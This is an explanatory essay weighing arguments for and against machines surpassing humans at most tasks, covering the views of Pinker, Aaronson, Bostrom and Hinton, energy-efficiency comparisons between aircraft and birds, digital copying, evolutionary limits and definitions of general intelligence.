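# Will AI and Robots Be Superior to Humans at Most Tasks? The Case For and Against

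## What does it mean to say that machines will be superior to humans?

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will be superior to humans compares engineered systems with evolved ones. Engineered systems are machines and programs that people design or train, including AI models and robots. Evolved systems are organisms, or parts of organisms, that natural selection has shaped. Engineered systems already outperform evolved ones at many tasks. For example, a crane can lift more than any labourer, and a calculator does arithmetic faster than any clerk. The disputed claim is that machines will do nearly every task better than humans.

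Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in a 2026 social media post that AI could soon contribute more to progress than people do in nearly every field, "vastly outperforming the best humans" (reported by Common Dreams in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, accepts that artificial systems can exceed natural ones at particular tasks, but denies that there is such a thing as all-purpose superiority.

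The disagreement matters because warnings of AI catastrophe rest on threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a technology could cause a catastrophe. In some of these, one step is that machines outdo people at nearly everything that counts. If machines don't, those accounts fail, but accounts that require machines to excel only at, say, breaking into computers would be unaffected.

### Possible, built and affordable

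"Machines will be superior" can mean that superior machines are physically possible, that someone will build them by a certain date, or that they will be cheap enough for people to use. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The argument that machines could think at a human level starts from an existence proof, an actual case showing that something is physically possible. A flying swan, for example, shows that a ten-kilogram object can fly, whatever the theory of flight. For human-level thought, the actual case is the brain. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, argues that thinking machines must be possible because people are thinking machines and have long since spread across the earth. This argument assumes that the brain is purely a physical mechanism, which Pinker and his opponents both accept.

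An existence proof of this kind shows only that machines could reach the human level. To argue that they could exceed it, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, imagines a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would arrive at special relativity within hours and at general relativity a few days later. Aaronson chose a simulated Einstein over a cleverer mind to avoid assuming anything that might be impossible. If thought is computation, a simulated Einstein can exist, and any program can be run faster. The claim about speed is the least secure step, because the brain proves only that thought is possible at the brain's own speed, and the factor of a thousand has to be justified by what is known about hardware. Pinker objects on other grounds,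 chiefly that experiments would still take just as long.

In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, the physicist David Deutsch argued that a computer could in principle do what a brain does. His argument was that a universal computer, with enough memory and time and the right program, can perform any computation that any physical object can perform, and brains are physical objects. Pinker agreed that this holds in theory, with unlimited time and computing power. Deutsch added that the knowledge needed to write the program is missing. He saw no sign of anyone achieving a general AI, though he was sure that somebody would one day.

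Forecasting a date requires different evidence, about the pace of research and the obstacles to it. Aaronson says explicitly that one could consistently hold that his sped-up Einstein would plainly count as superintelligent and that nobody will build one for millennia, if ever. Wang's forecast is "soon", but people could hold either position while agreeing entirely about physics.

Machines can also be compared with humans on price. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, quotes a 1965 NASA report in which man is "the lowest-cost, 150-pound, nonlinear, all-purpose computer system" that unskilled labour can mass-produce. The description is a joke, but price is a serious measure. A robot that folds laundry better than any person will stay in the laboratory if it costs a thousand times the wage, while a program that drafts letters somewhat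 worse than a secretary may still take over the work if it costs a hundredth of the wage.

Changes in price can also affect which kind of machine it makes sense to build. Deutsch gives the example of the washing machine. Half a century ago, it ran on a circuit board that could do nothing else. Today it contains a general-purpose processor, because programming a cheap universal chip costs less than designing a specialised one. Pinker replied that nobody would play modern video games on that chip, and Deutsch agreed that games call for specialised graphics hardware.

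### Some tasks, most tasks, all tasks

Both sides agree that machines are superior at some tasks. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, Pinker himself pointed out that a linear regression formula, which does little more than add up a few weighted facts about a case, can easily outperform human judgement. Elsewhere he has said that a few lines of code from the 1970s could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

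At the other extreme, a single counterexample refutes the claim that machines will be superior at "all tasks". Some counterexamples are tasks that require a human by definition, such as winning a footrace for people or being somebody's grandmother. This is one reason careful versions of the claim say "nearly every".

Whether machines are superior at "most" tasks depends on which tasks count and how much weight each gets. A forecaster might count job titles, hours of work, wages, or the tasks that decide wars and elections, and machines could hold a majority on one count and a small minority on another. A 2022 satire by Guzey shows how much the choice of list matters. Its narrator argues that machines are decades away from doing most "bird jobs" because no plane has ever thrown a goat off a cliff and eaten it, as an eagle can, or tipped a rival's eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick does.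 The claim is correct for that list, but the list leaves out how aircraft changed war, trade and travel. One reader commented that an engineer could build a goat-dragging machine that runs on digested goat, but nobody would have a reason to. When no machine does a task, the reason may be that the task is hard for machines, or merely that no one has wanted a machine for it.

The satire leaves out that an engineer's list can be just as one-sided. Someone who scores flight by speed and tonnage has also picked measures that favor aircraft.

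Superiority at every task could also mean either that one system does everything better than humans or that a large collection of specialised systems does so together. Pinker's doubts are mostly about the single system. He asks why anyone would care whether the best autonomous driver is also a good babysitter, and he expects specialised designs to be more efficient, as organs are in the body. Even if he is right, people outdone by thousands of specialised machines might not notice much difference. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson (2022) asks what happens once "the devices" can do everything important better than people can, a question that applies even if no single device can do it all.

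### Better than whom, and per what

The claim also depends on which humans machines are compared with. Machines easily outperform the average person at many skilled tasks, because the average person cannot translate Hungarian or read a chest scan. The same machines may do worse than the best expert in every field. But no living person is the best at every task, so that standard combines the skills of many people, such as a surgeon, a chess champion and a glassblower. Russell points to a different strength of real people, that most of them could do most jobs reasonably well. A machine could therefore be more capable overall than any individual who ever lived and still be worse than the best human at every task.

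Whether a machine is superior to a person depends partly on what tools the person has. A calculator outperforms a mathematician at long division, but not a mathematician who has a calculator. When the tool is itself an AI system, the question becomes what the person still adds to it, and the answer can change with each new model. Surveys of researchers about when machines will overtake people have to include a standard of comparison like this in the question.

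Other measures account for the resources used, such as performance per watt or per dollar. Flight shows how much these measures can change the comparison, because aircraft built by people and animals produced by natural selection can be rated on the same scale.

An aircraft easily beats a bird on speed and payload. A Boeing 747 crosses an ocean at about 900 kilometres an hour with some four hundred people aboard. But a swallow can land on a twig, refuel on insects it catches in the air, heal small injuries overnight and use the same food to produce more swallows. No airliner can do any of this. It needs a runway, a refinery and a factory, and whether to include those in the comparison is another decision about how to measure superiority. Reproduction is arguably not part of flying, but it becomes relevant if the question is what it takes to keep a thousand flyers in the air for a century.

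Energy efficiency looks like a more neutral measure, but there are two ways to calculate it. AI Impacts (2020), a research group, compared two flying animals and ten flying machines to learn something about how built minds might compare with evolved ones. It calculated how far each flyer travels on a given amount of energy, and then multiplied that distance by the flyer's mass. Four of the twelve show the pattern.

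| Flyer | Mass × distance per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

One kilojoule, about a quarter of a food calorie, moves the airliner two millimetres and the butterfly at least a hundred kilometres. Measuring distance per unit of energy favours anything tiny. Multiplying that distance by the flyer's mass takes weight into account, and on the lower estimates the butterfly then scores below several of the aircraft. But this counts the flyer's own mass, and an albatross carries no freight, so its score is of little use to a shipping company.

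The result also depends on which machines and animals are compared. In the first edition of *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, the albatross was two to eight times as energy efficient as the 747, measured by mass times distance. *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, reported that evolution had "mostly won". In October 2022 AI Impacts added the Zephyr to the comparison, which put human-engineered designs ahead on that measure.

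The Zephyr figure is suspect, however. Multiplying a score in the middle column by the strength of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, gives a pure number that, for level flight in still air, cannot exceed the ratio of the wing's lift to the craft's drag. That number is roughly 4 to 8 for the 747, 14 to 29 for the albatross and near 1,100 for the Zephyr, yet the best sailplanes ever built have a lift-to-drag ratio of about 70. AI Impacts did not count energy gained from wind and sunlight, which may well explain the excess, since the Zephyr runs on sunlight. Whether to count sunlight again depends on the measure. An operator who buys fuel can leave it out because it costs nothing.

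### Trade-offs and the frontier

These reversals come from trade-offs, where improving one property of a design worsens another. Long, narrow wings let an albatross glide for hours over open sea but would get in its way in a forest. A strong undercarriage makes an aircraft's landings safer but adds weight to every flight.

Engineers and economists describe such trade-offs with a Pareto frontier, the set of designs for which no change improves one property without worsening another. Suppose that only speed and landing space matter. An aircraft that is slower than a rival and also needs a longer runway lies off the frontier, and nobody should choose it. The airliner and the swallow may both lie on the frontier, since one is very fast and the other can land on a twig. No further fact about flight will rank them, so somebody has to decide how much extra landing space a given gain in speed is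 worth.

Calling a machine "superior" can therefore mean that it is better on the one property under discussion, better under a particular weighting of many properties, or at least as good on all of them and better on some. Only the last kind of superiority holds whatever one values, and a 747 is not superior to a swallow in that sense.

We can't conclude that such a victory is impossible in general, because existing designs may not lie on the frontier. AI Impacts calls its results weak evidence about what animals or machines could achieve, partly because neither group was optimized only for energy efficiency. The albatross also has to breed, and one of the machines had to carry a human across the English Channel. If the human brain and body lie well inside the frontier, a machine could improve on them in every respect at once. If they lie close to it, machines will do better in some respects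 and worse in others, unless new materials or methods move the frontier.

### Where the disputants stand

Pinker accepts that machines can surpass living things at particular tasks but rejects the idea of exceeding human intelligence in general, and critics sometimes answer only one of these claims. In 2018 he wrote that jets have surpassed the flying ability of eagles, but in the same extract he called it nonsensical to ask when an AI will "exceed human-level intelligence", because he takes intelligence to be a collection of devices for particular problems. In the 2022 exchange he compared superintelligence to the "superpower" of comic books, arguing that different technologies will let machines fly or see X-rays but will never produce Superman. Aaronson answered that Pinker had moved from calling superintelligence incoherent, like a square circle, to calling it physically impossible, like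 a perpetual motion machine, which anyone could recognise but physics rules out. If that is the objection, Pinker needs to explain which physical fact forbids superintelligence.

Russell does not measure intelligence on a single scale. He notes that chimpanzees beat humans at some tests of short-term memory, yet their prospects are worse because they share a planet with humans. In 2020 he thought it "conceivable", a word he deliberately chose over "plausible", that machines would make better decisions than humans across the board. He was still reasonably confident that superintelligent AI would arrive by the end of the century, though he believed most experts would give an earlier date.

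The argument resumed in the autumn of 2026, when Pinker published an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist"), Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, but he still held that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence. He assumes that the improvement will continue and does not specify how to measure intelligence. Pinker's premise is true of every mechanism, including the human brain. A machine could be hopeless at a vast number of problems and still be better than people at all the ones people can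 solve, so the premise counts against across-the-board superiority only if machines do badly at a good share of what humans do well.

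## Why expect engineered systems to overtake evolved ones?

People who expect machines to overtake living things usually rely on one of three arguments: that brains and bodies show what physical systems can do, that digital computers have advantages no brain can have, or that engineers escape the limits on natural selection. The arguments are largely independent, so a flaw in one does little to weaken the others.

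### Brains and bodies as an existence proof

The brain serves as an existence proof only for human-level thought. The full argument also covers bodies, and goes on to claim that machines could do better:

1. Brains and bodies are physical systems.
2. What one physical system can do, another could do too.
3. So a machine could do anything that a brain or a body can do.
4. Nothing suggests that brains and bodies are the best systems that physics allows.
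5. So a machine could probably do better.

Premise 2 is better supported for thought than for bodies. Deutsch's argument about universal computers supports it for thought, but a computer that simulates a stomach can't digest food. Skin shows that a material can close its own cuts, but perhaps only living cells can do it that well, and a robot covered in living cells would be partly an organism. The example of skin therefore doesn't establish whether metal and plastic could ever do the same.

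Premise 4 is that evidence is lacking, so it needs to be checked separately for each ability. For computation, the physical limits seem to be far above the brain's capacity. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The paper's highest figure for simulating a human brain at normal speed is 10²⁵. But Lloyd's figure is a theoretical limit, and nobody knows how to build a computer that comes close to it.

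Even if all five steps hold, they don't establish how much an artificial mind would cost. Sotala collects estimates of the computing power it would need, which range from 10¹¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, a hundred-trillion-fold difference. The high estimates are for copying a particular human brain in detail, and the low ones are for a program that gets similar results by a different method. Depending on which is right, a mind might run on an old laptop or might need more computing power than anyone can afford.

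The argument also doesn't show when this will happen or how engineers can find the design, which may be the hardest part. The largest supercomputers reached 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, the bottom of the range for simulating a brain in detail, yet nobody has simulated a human mind, because nobody knows precisely enough what to simulate. AI companies get around this by training their systems, which lets them build systems without fully understanding how they work. But the existence of brains doesn't guarantee that training will find everything evolution found.

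### Faster parts and faster minds

The second argument is about what happens after a machine reaches the human level:

1. Digital computers have properties that brains lack, such as fast components, room to grow and exact copying.
2. These properties make a mind more capable.
3. So a digital mind that matched a human in other respects would be more capable than a human.

The best-known version of this argument is in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom listed five hardware advantages, with figures, and five software advantages. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list.

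| | Human brain | Digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second, one component | about 200 | about 2 billion |
| Signal speed, metres per second | 120 at most | 300 million |
| Largest volume that a signal can cross and recross in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 m³ | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ m³ |
| Number of components | just under 100 billion neurons | no limit until very high physical ones |
| Items in working memory | four or five | no fixed limit |
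| Long-term storage | about 1 billion bits, on one estimate | roughly 100 billion bits in a cheap phone |

Signal speed limits how large a brain or computer can be if a signal must cross it and return within ten milliseconds. A nerve signal travelling at 120 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in the five milliseconds available for each crossing, so a brain can be at most 60 centimetres across. Electronic signals would allow a computer the size of a dwarf planet. A human brain takes up only about an eightieth of the volume its fastest nerve fibres would allow, so on these figures something else keeps it small. Bostrom suggests the skull and the energy supply, neither of which limits a warehouse full of computers. Size doesn't guarantee intelligence, though, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's.

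In the first row of the table, the one people quote most, a component at 2 gigahertz completes ten million steps for every step of a neuron. But the brain's neurons all work at once, so a computer wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person. Suppose a single processor had to update 100 billion neurons one at a time, and each update took only one step. To match neurons that update 200 times a second, it would have to complete 20 trillion steps a second. It completes 2 billion, so it would run ten thousand times slower than the brain. Ten thousand such processors would match the brain's speed under these assumptions, but a real simulation would need many more, because each neuron receives signals from thousands of others.

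AI chips contain thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. However, extra units only help with work that can be divided. Sotala explains this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on n processors, the job finishes 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster than on one processor. When nine tenths of a job can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it 9.9 times faster, and even a billion can't make it more than ten times faster, because the last tenth has to happen in order. Sotala concludes that a huge increase in computing power might produce only a modest increase in speed. The added power could still let a mind consider more things at once, much as a larger working memory would.

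The brain's slow neurons limit how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Bostrom points out that anything the brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred sequential steps. A computer can perform billions in that time. This is why calculators easily beat people at long division, where each digit depends on the one before. For decades, however, slow neurons did not put people at a disadvantage to computers in recognising faces.

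Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, accept that a transistor can't replace a neuron one for one. *How smart could a superintelligence get*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that reproducing one neuron pulse takes a thousand transistor operations in a row. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times, so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a human.

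This estimate is only about possible machines. It relies on every neuron having its own circuits, all running at once, and it leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that scientists disagree about how many transistors that work takes, but say they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in sequence. They also say that the speed comes only after people have worked out which computations to run. The estimate is a convincing argument that the brain's speed isn't a physical maximum, but it is little help in predicting how fast the first human-level machine would be, since many parts of the program would probably have to share a limited number of chips.

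Slow communication can also hold a computer back, because a processor sits idle until numbers arrive from memory or another chip. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore compared brains and computers by traversed edges per second, a measure of how quickly a computer moves information internally. It put the brain at 18 to 640 trillion, ahead of the supercomputers of the day by less than a factor of ten. The brain had this small lead even though its components are ten million times slower. The estimate depends on several assumptions about how the brain works, and computers have improved since.

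A fast mind would also have to interact with a world much slower than itself. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace summarises his suggestion that such a mind could partly cope by being very small or by living in a virtual environment. That would work for a mathematician, who needs nothing from outside, but a biologist would still have to wait for the mice to grow up, which is Pinker's objection to Aaronson's sped-up Einstein. Speed would nonetheless be valuable wherever most of the work is thinking. Sotala calculates that a mind only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than a month on them every year.

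### Copies that learn from each other

Software can be copied, and this advantage doesn't depend on any estimate of how fast a brain computes. A child takes nine months to gestate and two or three decades to become a productive worker. Using 2010 figures, Sotala puts the cost of raising a child in the United States for 18 years at $216,000 to $252,000. Copying a trained program produces another worker as soon as a computer is available to run it, and the copy starts with everything the original had learned.

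Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, explained why brains can't copy what they have learned the way digital systems can. Hinton helped develop neural networks, programs that store what they have learned as weights, numbers that set the strength of each connection. Digital chips are built to give identical results, so the same weights work on any of them. When a chip fails, its owner can load the weights onto another, and in this sense the program is immortal. Getting identical results requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.

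Engineers could instead use analog hardware, which computes with physical quantities such as voltages. It can run on very little power if the program learns to exploit the quirks of one particular device. But what the program learns is then useless on any other device, and it is lost when the original device fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation, and brains work the same way. A person can't pass on the strengths of her synapses, because they work only in her own brain. She has to teach a pupil to imitate what she says and does, which Hinton describes as slow and painful.

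Digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster than people can. If a thousand copies each read a different shelf of a library, each copy works out how its weights should change. The developer then averages the changes and applies the result to all of them, so every copy learns something from every shelf. Hinton says this is why chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He adds that digital computers can use backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error, and that nobody has found an equally scalable procedure for analog hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological computation.

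*The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), a paper on a learning method that might suit analog chips, accepts that programs for such chips can't be copied to millions of machines, in exchange for what could be substantial energy savings. At least with current hardware, then, there is a trade-off between easy copying and low power use. The builders of digital computers chose easy copying, and their machines use more electricity as a result.

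Hinton's argument best supports the claim that machines can learn more in total. It doesn't show that they learn more from each example, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the language that a chatbot is trained on. Where experience is scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of accident, even a thousand copies may have too little to learn from. Averaging also requires copies with the same internal format. Bostrom noted in 2014 that arbitrary digital minds couldn't simply swap memories, and that the first simulations of human brains couldn't do so at all.

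A thousand copies of a digital worker might not achieve a thousand times as much as one. Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, counted scientific and technological advances using four lists and found that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about the same factor, so the extra scientists appeared to have added nothing. He blamed poor organisation, which identical digital workers might avoid. Other commenters replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. One, who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments were fairly simple, but a few years later a publishable result required stacking several perfect layers and attaching wires at exact positions.

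Goetz's figures are weak evidence because people who compile lists of significant advances tend to pick a similar number from each period, however much science gets done. But if the easy discoveries do run out, copies would face the same problem as people.

Bostrom also expected copies to cooperate better than people, since a "copy clan" would share a single goal. Sotala is more cautious, arguing that minds engineered without self-interest might cooperate perfectly, but copies of a human mind might get on no better than humans do. Two copies who each want to be in charge are rivals, even though their goal is in one sense the same.

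The last software advantage is that programmers can edit a program and see what happens, which is difficult and usually unethical with a living brain. Sotala illustrates how much better methods can achieve with a standard production planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

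Production planning is a well-defined problem, though, and a mind may be harder to improve. Sotala says that most of the software advantages require minds that are easy to understand and modify. If intelligence has a compact theory, like relativity, a machine that learned the theory could redesign itself. If intelligence is more like a collection of separate tricks, improvement might be slow. Sotala imagined that an AI might read its own design documents. Today's large language models have no such documents for most of what they have learned, only billions of weights that anyone with access can alter but nobody can fully interpret. Copying and sharing already look like solid advantages, while the advantage from editing depends on future research.

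### Limits that engineers escape

The third argument looks at how evolution produces its designs:

1. Natural selection can use only materials that cells can make, and it proceeds by small steps that each have to survive.
2. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not be what people want.
3. Engineers can use other materials, make large changes and pursue other goals.
4. So engineers can sometimes build something better, by human standards, than evolution has.

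The most careful treatment is Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), which is about drugs, gene therapies and other ways of enhancing humans. They begin with what they call the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a proposed change would really improve us, why haven't we already evolved to be that way? Someone who can't answer this should suspect that the improvement has a hidden drawback. The paper describes three kinds of good answer.

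One reason is that the trade-offs that shaped the brain have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous when food was scarce, but many people today would gladly burn more calories for more mental energy. A baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal, a limit that caesarean sections have partly removed. These limits constrain machines even less, since birth doesn't restrict the size of a data centre, and it can draw far more power than any animal could get from food.

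Bostrom and Sandberg call another kind of answer value discordance, meaning that people want something other than what natural selection favours. Their example is contraception. A convenient way to switch off fertility would be disastrous for an organism's genes, so the body's lack of one isn't an engineering failure, and people can improve on nature here without superior engineering. Value discordance explains why many machines outperform living things. An ox has to grow, digest grass, resist disease and produce calves, but a farmer who wants to plough a field needs only the pulling. A tractor ploughs better because its designers could ignore the rest, so its success is little evidence about whether anyone could build something that does all of these things better than an ox.

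Then there are evolutionary restrictions, things that natural selection can't do or hasn't had time to do. No animal has diamond teeth or a titanium skeleton, however useful they would be. Cells build with proteins in water, and adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy released by the reaction that powers most enzymes. Bostrom and Sandberg also doubt that evolution could have produced silicon chips. These restrictions answer the optimality challenge for much of the list in *Superintelligence*. For example, animals would presumably have benefited from signals that travel at the speed of light, but cells couldn't make the parts.

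Natural selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a large change would improve it. The human appendix may be an example. It sometimes becomes infected, and before surgery an infection was often fatal, so people would probably have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected than a larger one, so selection works against shrinking it gradually, while a surgeon can remove it in one step.

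Other flaws arise because bodies inherit their layout from earlier species. In mammals, a nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down into the chest, loops around a large artery and comes back up the neck. The route was short in fishlike ancestors but is several metres long in a giraffe. An engineer who noticed such a detour could reroute the cable in the next model.

The way genes are inherited can keep evolution from reaching the best outcome. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, and people with two copies have a serious blood disease. Ideally, everyone would have exactly one copy. But when both parents have one, each child has a 25 percent chance of getting two, so natural selection can't produce that result. Medicine could give everyone the gene's benefit with a drug.

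Some evolved improvements haven't had time to spread. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for 5,000 to 10,000 years and still hasn't reached every population. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that starts in one person in ten thousand and raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 230,000 years to reach half the population. By contrast, a carmaker can put a better brake into every new car within a few years.

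Engineers face some of the same constraints. Companies keep old designs because customers and suppliers have adapted to them, and a large change that would pay off in ten years can bankrupt a firm in two. Training a neural network is a search by small steps, each of which has to reduce the program's errors, so in that respect it is more like breeding than drawing up a design. But engineers can start from scratch or borrow a part from an unrelated machine, which animal evolution can't do.

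### What billions of years of testing are worth

*The Wisdom of Nature* gives reasons to doubt that machines will beat living things at everything. Bostrom and Sandberg observe that evolution has produced systems far more complex and capable than anything engineers had designed by 2008, and say it would be foolish to assume, without strong evidence, that we can do better. They consider this worry partly right. Even repairing the body is hard, and they cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. They also urge caution about appealing to new tools and materials, because evolution has often achieved with primitive means what modern technology can't.

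Their optimism is about small changes. Fitting a car with winter tyres, they say, is much easier than designing a car, and a poor mechanic who could never build a BMW can still turn one into a crude rain collector. Someone who enhances a human keeps nearly everything evolution produced and changes one part of it, while someone who builds a robot from scratch has to replace all of that or find a purpose for which most of it is unnecessary. But engineers can experiment much more freely on machines than doctors can on people, because a failed prototype hurts nobody.

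A defender of living things can add that evolution has tested its designs in the real world for billions of years. Each organism had to work as a whole despite bad weather, parasites, injuries and enemies, and the designs that failed left no descendants. Engineers test a few prototypes against the problems they have thought of. A body therefore contains solutions to problems that no engineer has noticed yet, so a machine that outperforms it in the laboratory may not do so outside.

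How much room evolution has left for improvement depends on how long selection has worked on the part. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes Yudkowsky on ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the fuel used by cells. He grants that it may be close to 100 percent efficient, but notes that it is over 1.5 billion years old and that all biological metabolism depends on it. The biological "software" for general intelligence is far younger, even younger than neurons, and he thinks it is nowhere near its limit. The post disputes his separate claim that the brain is an inefficient computer, but the point about age doesn't depend on who is right about that.

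A recent design can still be good, since it can reuse old and excellent components. A part that has reached the physical limit of efficiency can still be outperformed by a larger one. The skull limits the size of a human brain, but a commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argued that even if chips never become more efficient than brains, their owners can buy more chips and more electricity.

The skills people use in modern work are their newest. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Bostrom and Sandberg note that some hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count no higher than five or ten. Programming is less than two centuries old. Natural selection has had almost no time to shape brains for these skills, so billions of years of evolutionary testing give us little reason to think humans do them well, though they give us more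 reason to think animals see, balance and heal well.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that people see without effort because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision, but they do engineering, programming and business strategy with "clunky general-purpose cognition". He suggests that a machine could have dedicated machinery for those fields too. It might then beat people at their most prestigious work through specialisation, without having greater general intelligence.

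## Is there a general intelligence that machines can have more of?

Most predictions of superintelligence, unlike Bostrom's suggestion, assume that general intelligence exists and that machines will have more of it than people do. Wang, for example, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Common Dreams reported. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person is easier to define than one that is a thousand times smarter, because smartness, unlike speed, has no agreed units. Pinker thinks the word "smartness" doesn't name a quantity at all.

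### Pinker's definition

In his first exchange with Aaronson, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Using information means doing computations that reflect the logic, cause and effect, and statistical patterns of the world. Attaining a goal usually means balancing several competing goals. On this definition, a strategy can be called intelligent only relative to a specific goal and environment. A clever basketball tactic becomes stupid if the team is trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that AI will bring better and better gadgets but no all-purpose superintelligence.

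Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A basketball player who moves from college to the professional game uses the same brain to work out new tactics and to drive a car. We therefore can't determine how many kinds of system are needed by counting goals and environments. One system might handle thousands of them, or each might need its own, and we can learn which only from evidence about actual minds and machines.

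Pinker also complained that no logician had set out what an ideal general intelligence would do. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, replied by pointing to AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Aspden admitted that no computer could run it.

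Hutter and his student Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the same ideas to define a score for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

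This formula starts from goals and environments, as Pinker does, and still produces a single number. But the number depends on the weights, which are based on the length of the shortest program and so vary with the programming language. A different language can change which of two agents scores higher. An agent could also score well in simple environments that nobody cares about. The formula shows that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but we can't use it to determine whether GPT-6 has more of it than a person.

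François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that all intelligence is specialised. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. He thought the human brain is specialised for living as a human, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body on the sea floor. The theorem is correct, but "all possible problems" includes those from worlds where the past is no guide to the future and learning is useless. People and machines face problems from a single world with stable patterns, where one method can outperform another at nearly everything.

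### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued similarly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do.

Russell doesn't believe in a single scale either, but said in the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast that nobody needs one to call humans more intelligent than chimpanzees. Alexander makes the same point with *On The Impossibility Of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that machines can never be bigger than people because size isn't a single quantity. A snake may be many feet long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface but contains almost nothing. Yet a cruise ship is plainly bigger than a person because it is bigger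 on every measure.

The spoof shows that we can sometimes compare things that differ on many dimensions, but not that future AI will resemble the cruise ship. If machines beat people on some dimensions and lose on others, we again have to choose how much weight to give each one.

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called g. The blogger Sarah Constantin pointed out that Pinker defends g, and asked why it shouldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker answered, in his second exchange with Aaronson, that g describes differences among people and doesn't explain how thinking works. He compared it to the overall score a consumer magazine gives a car. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but the score doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design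 a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania suggested to Pinker that arguments over whether g is real may have led people to imagine a single scale running through animals, humans and machines.

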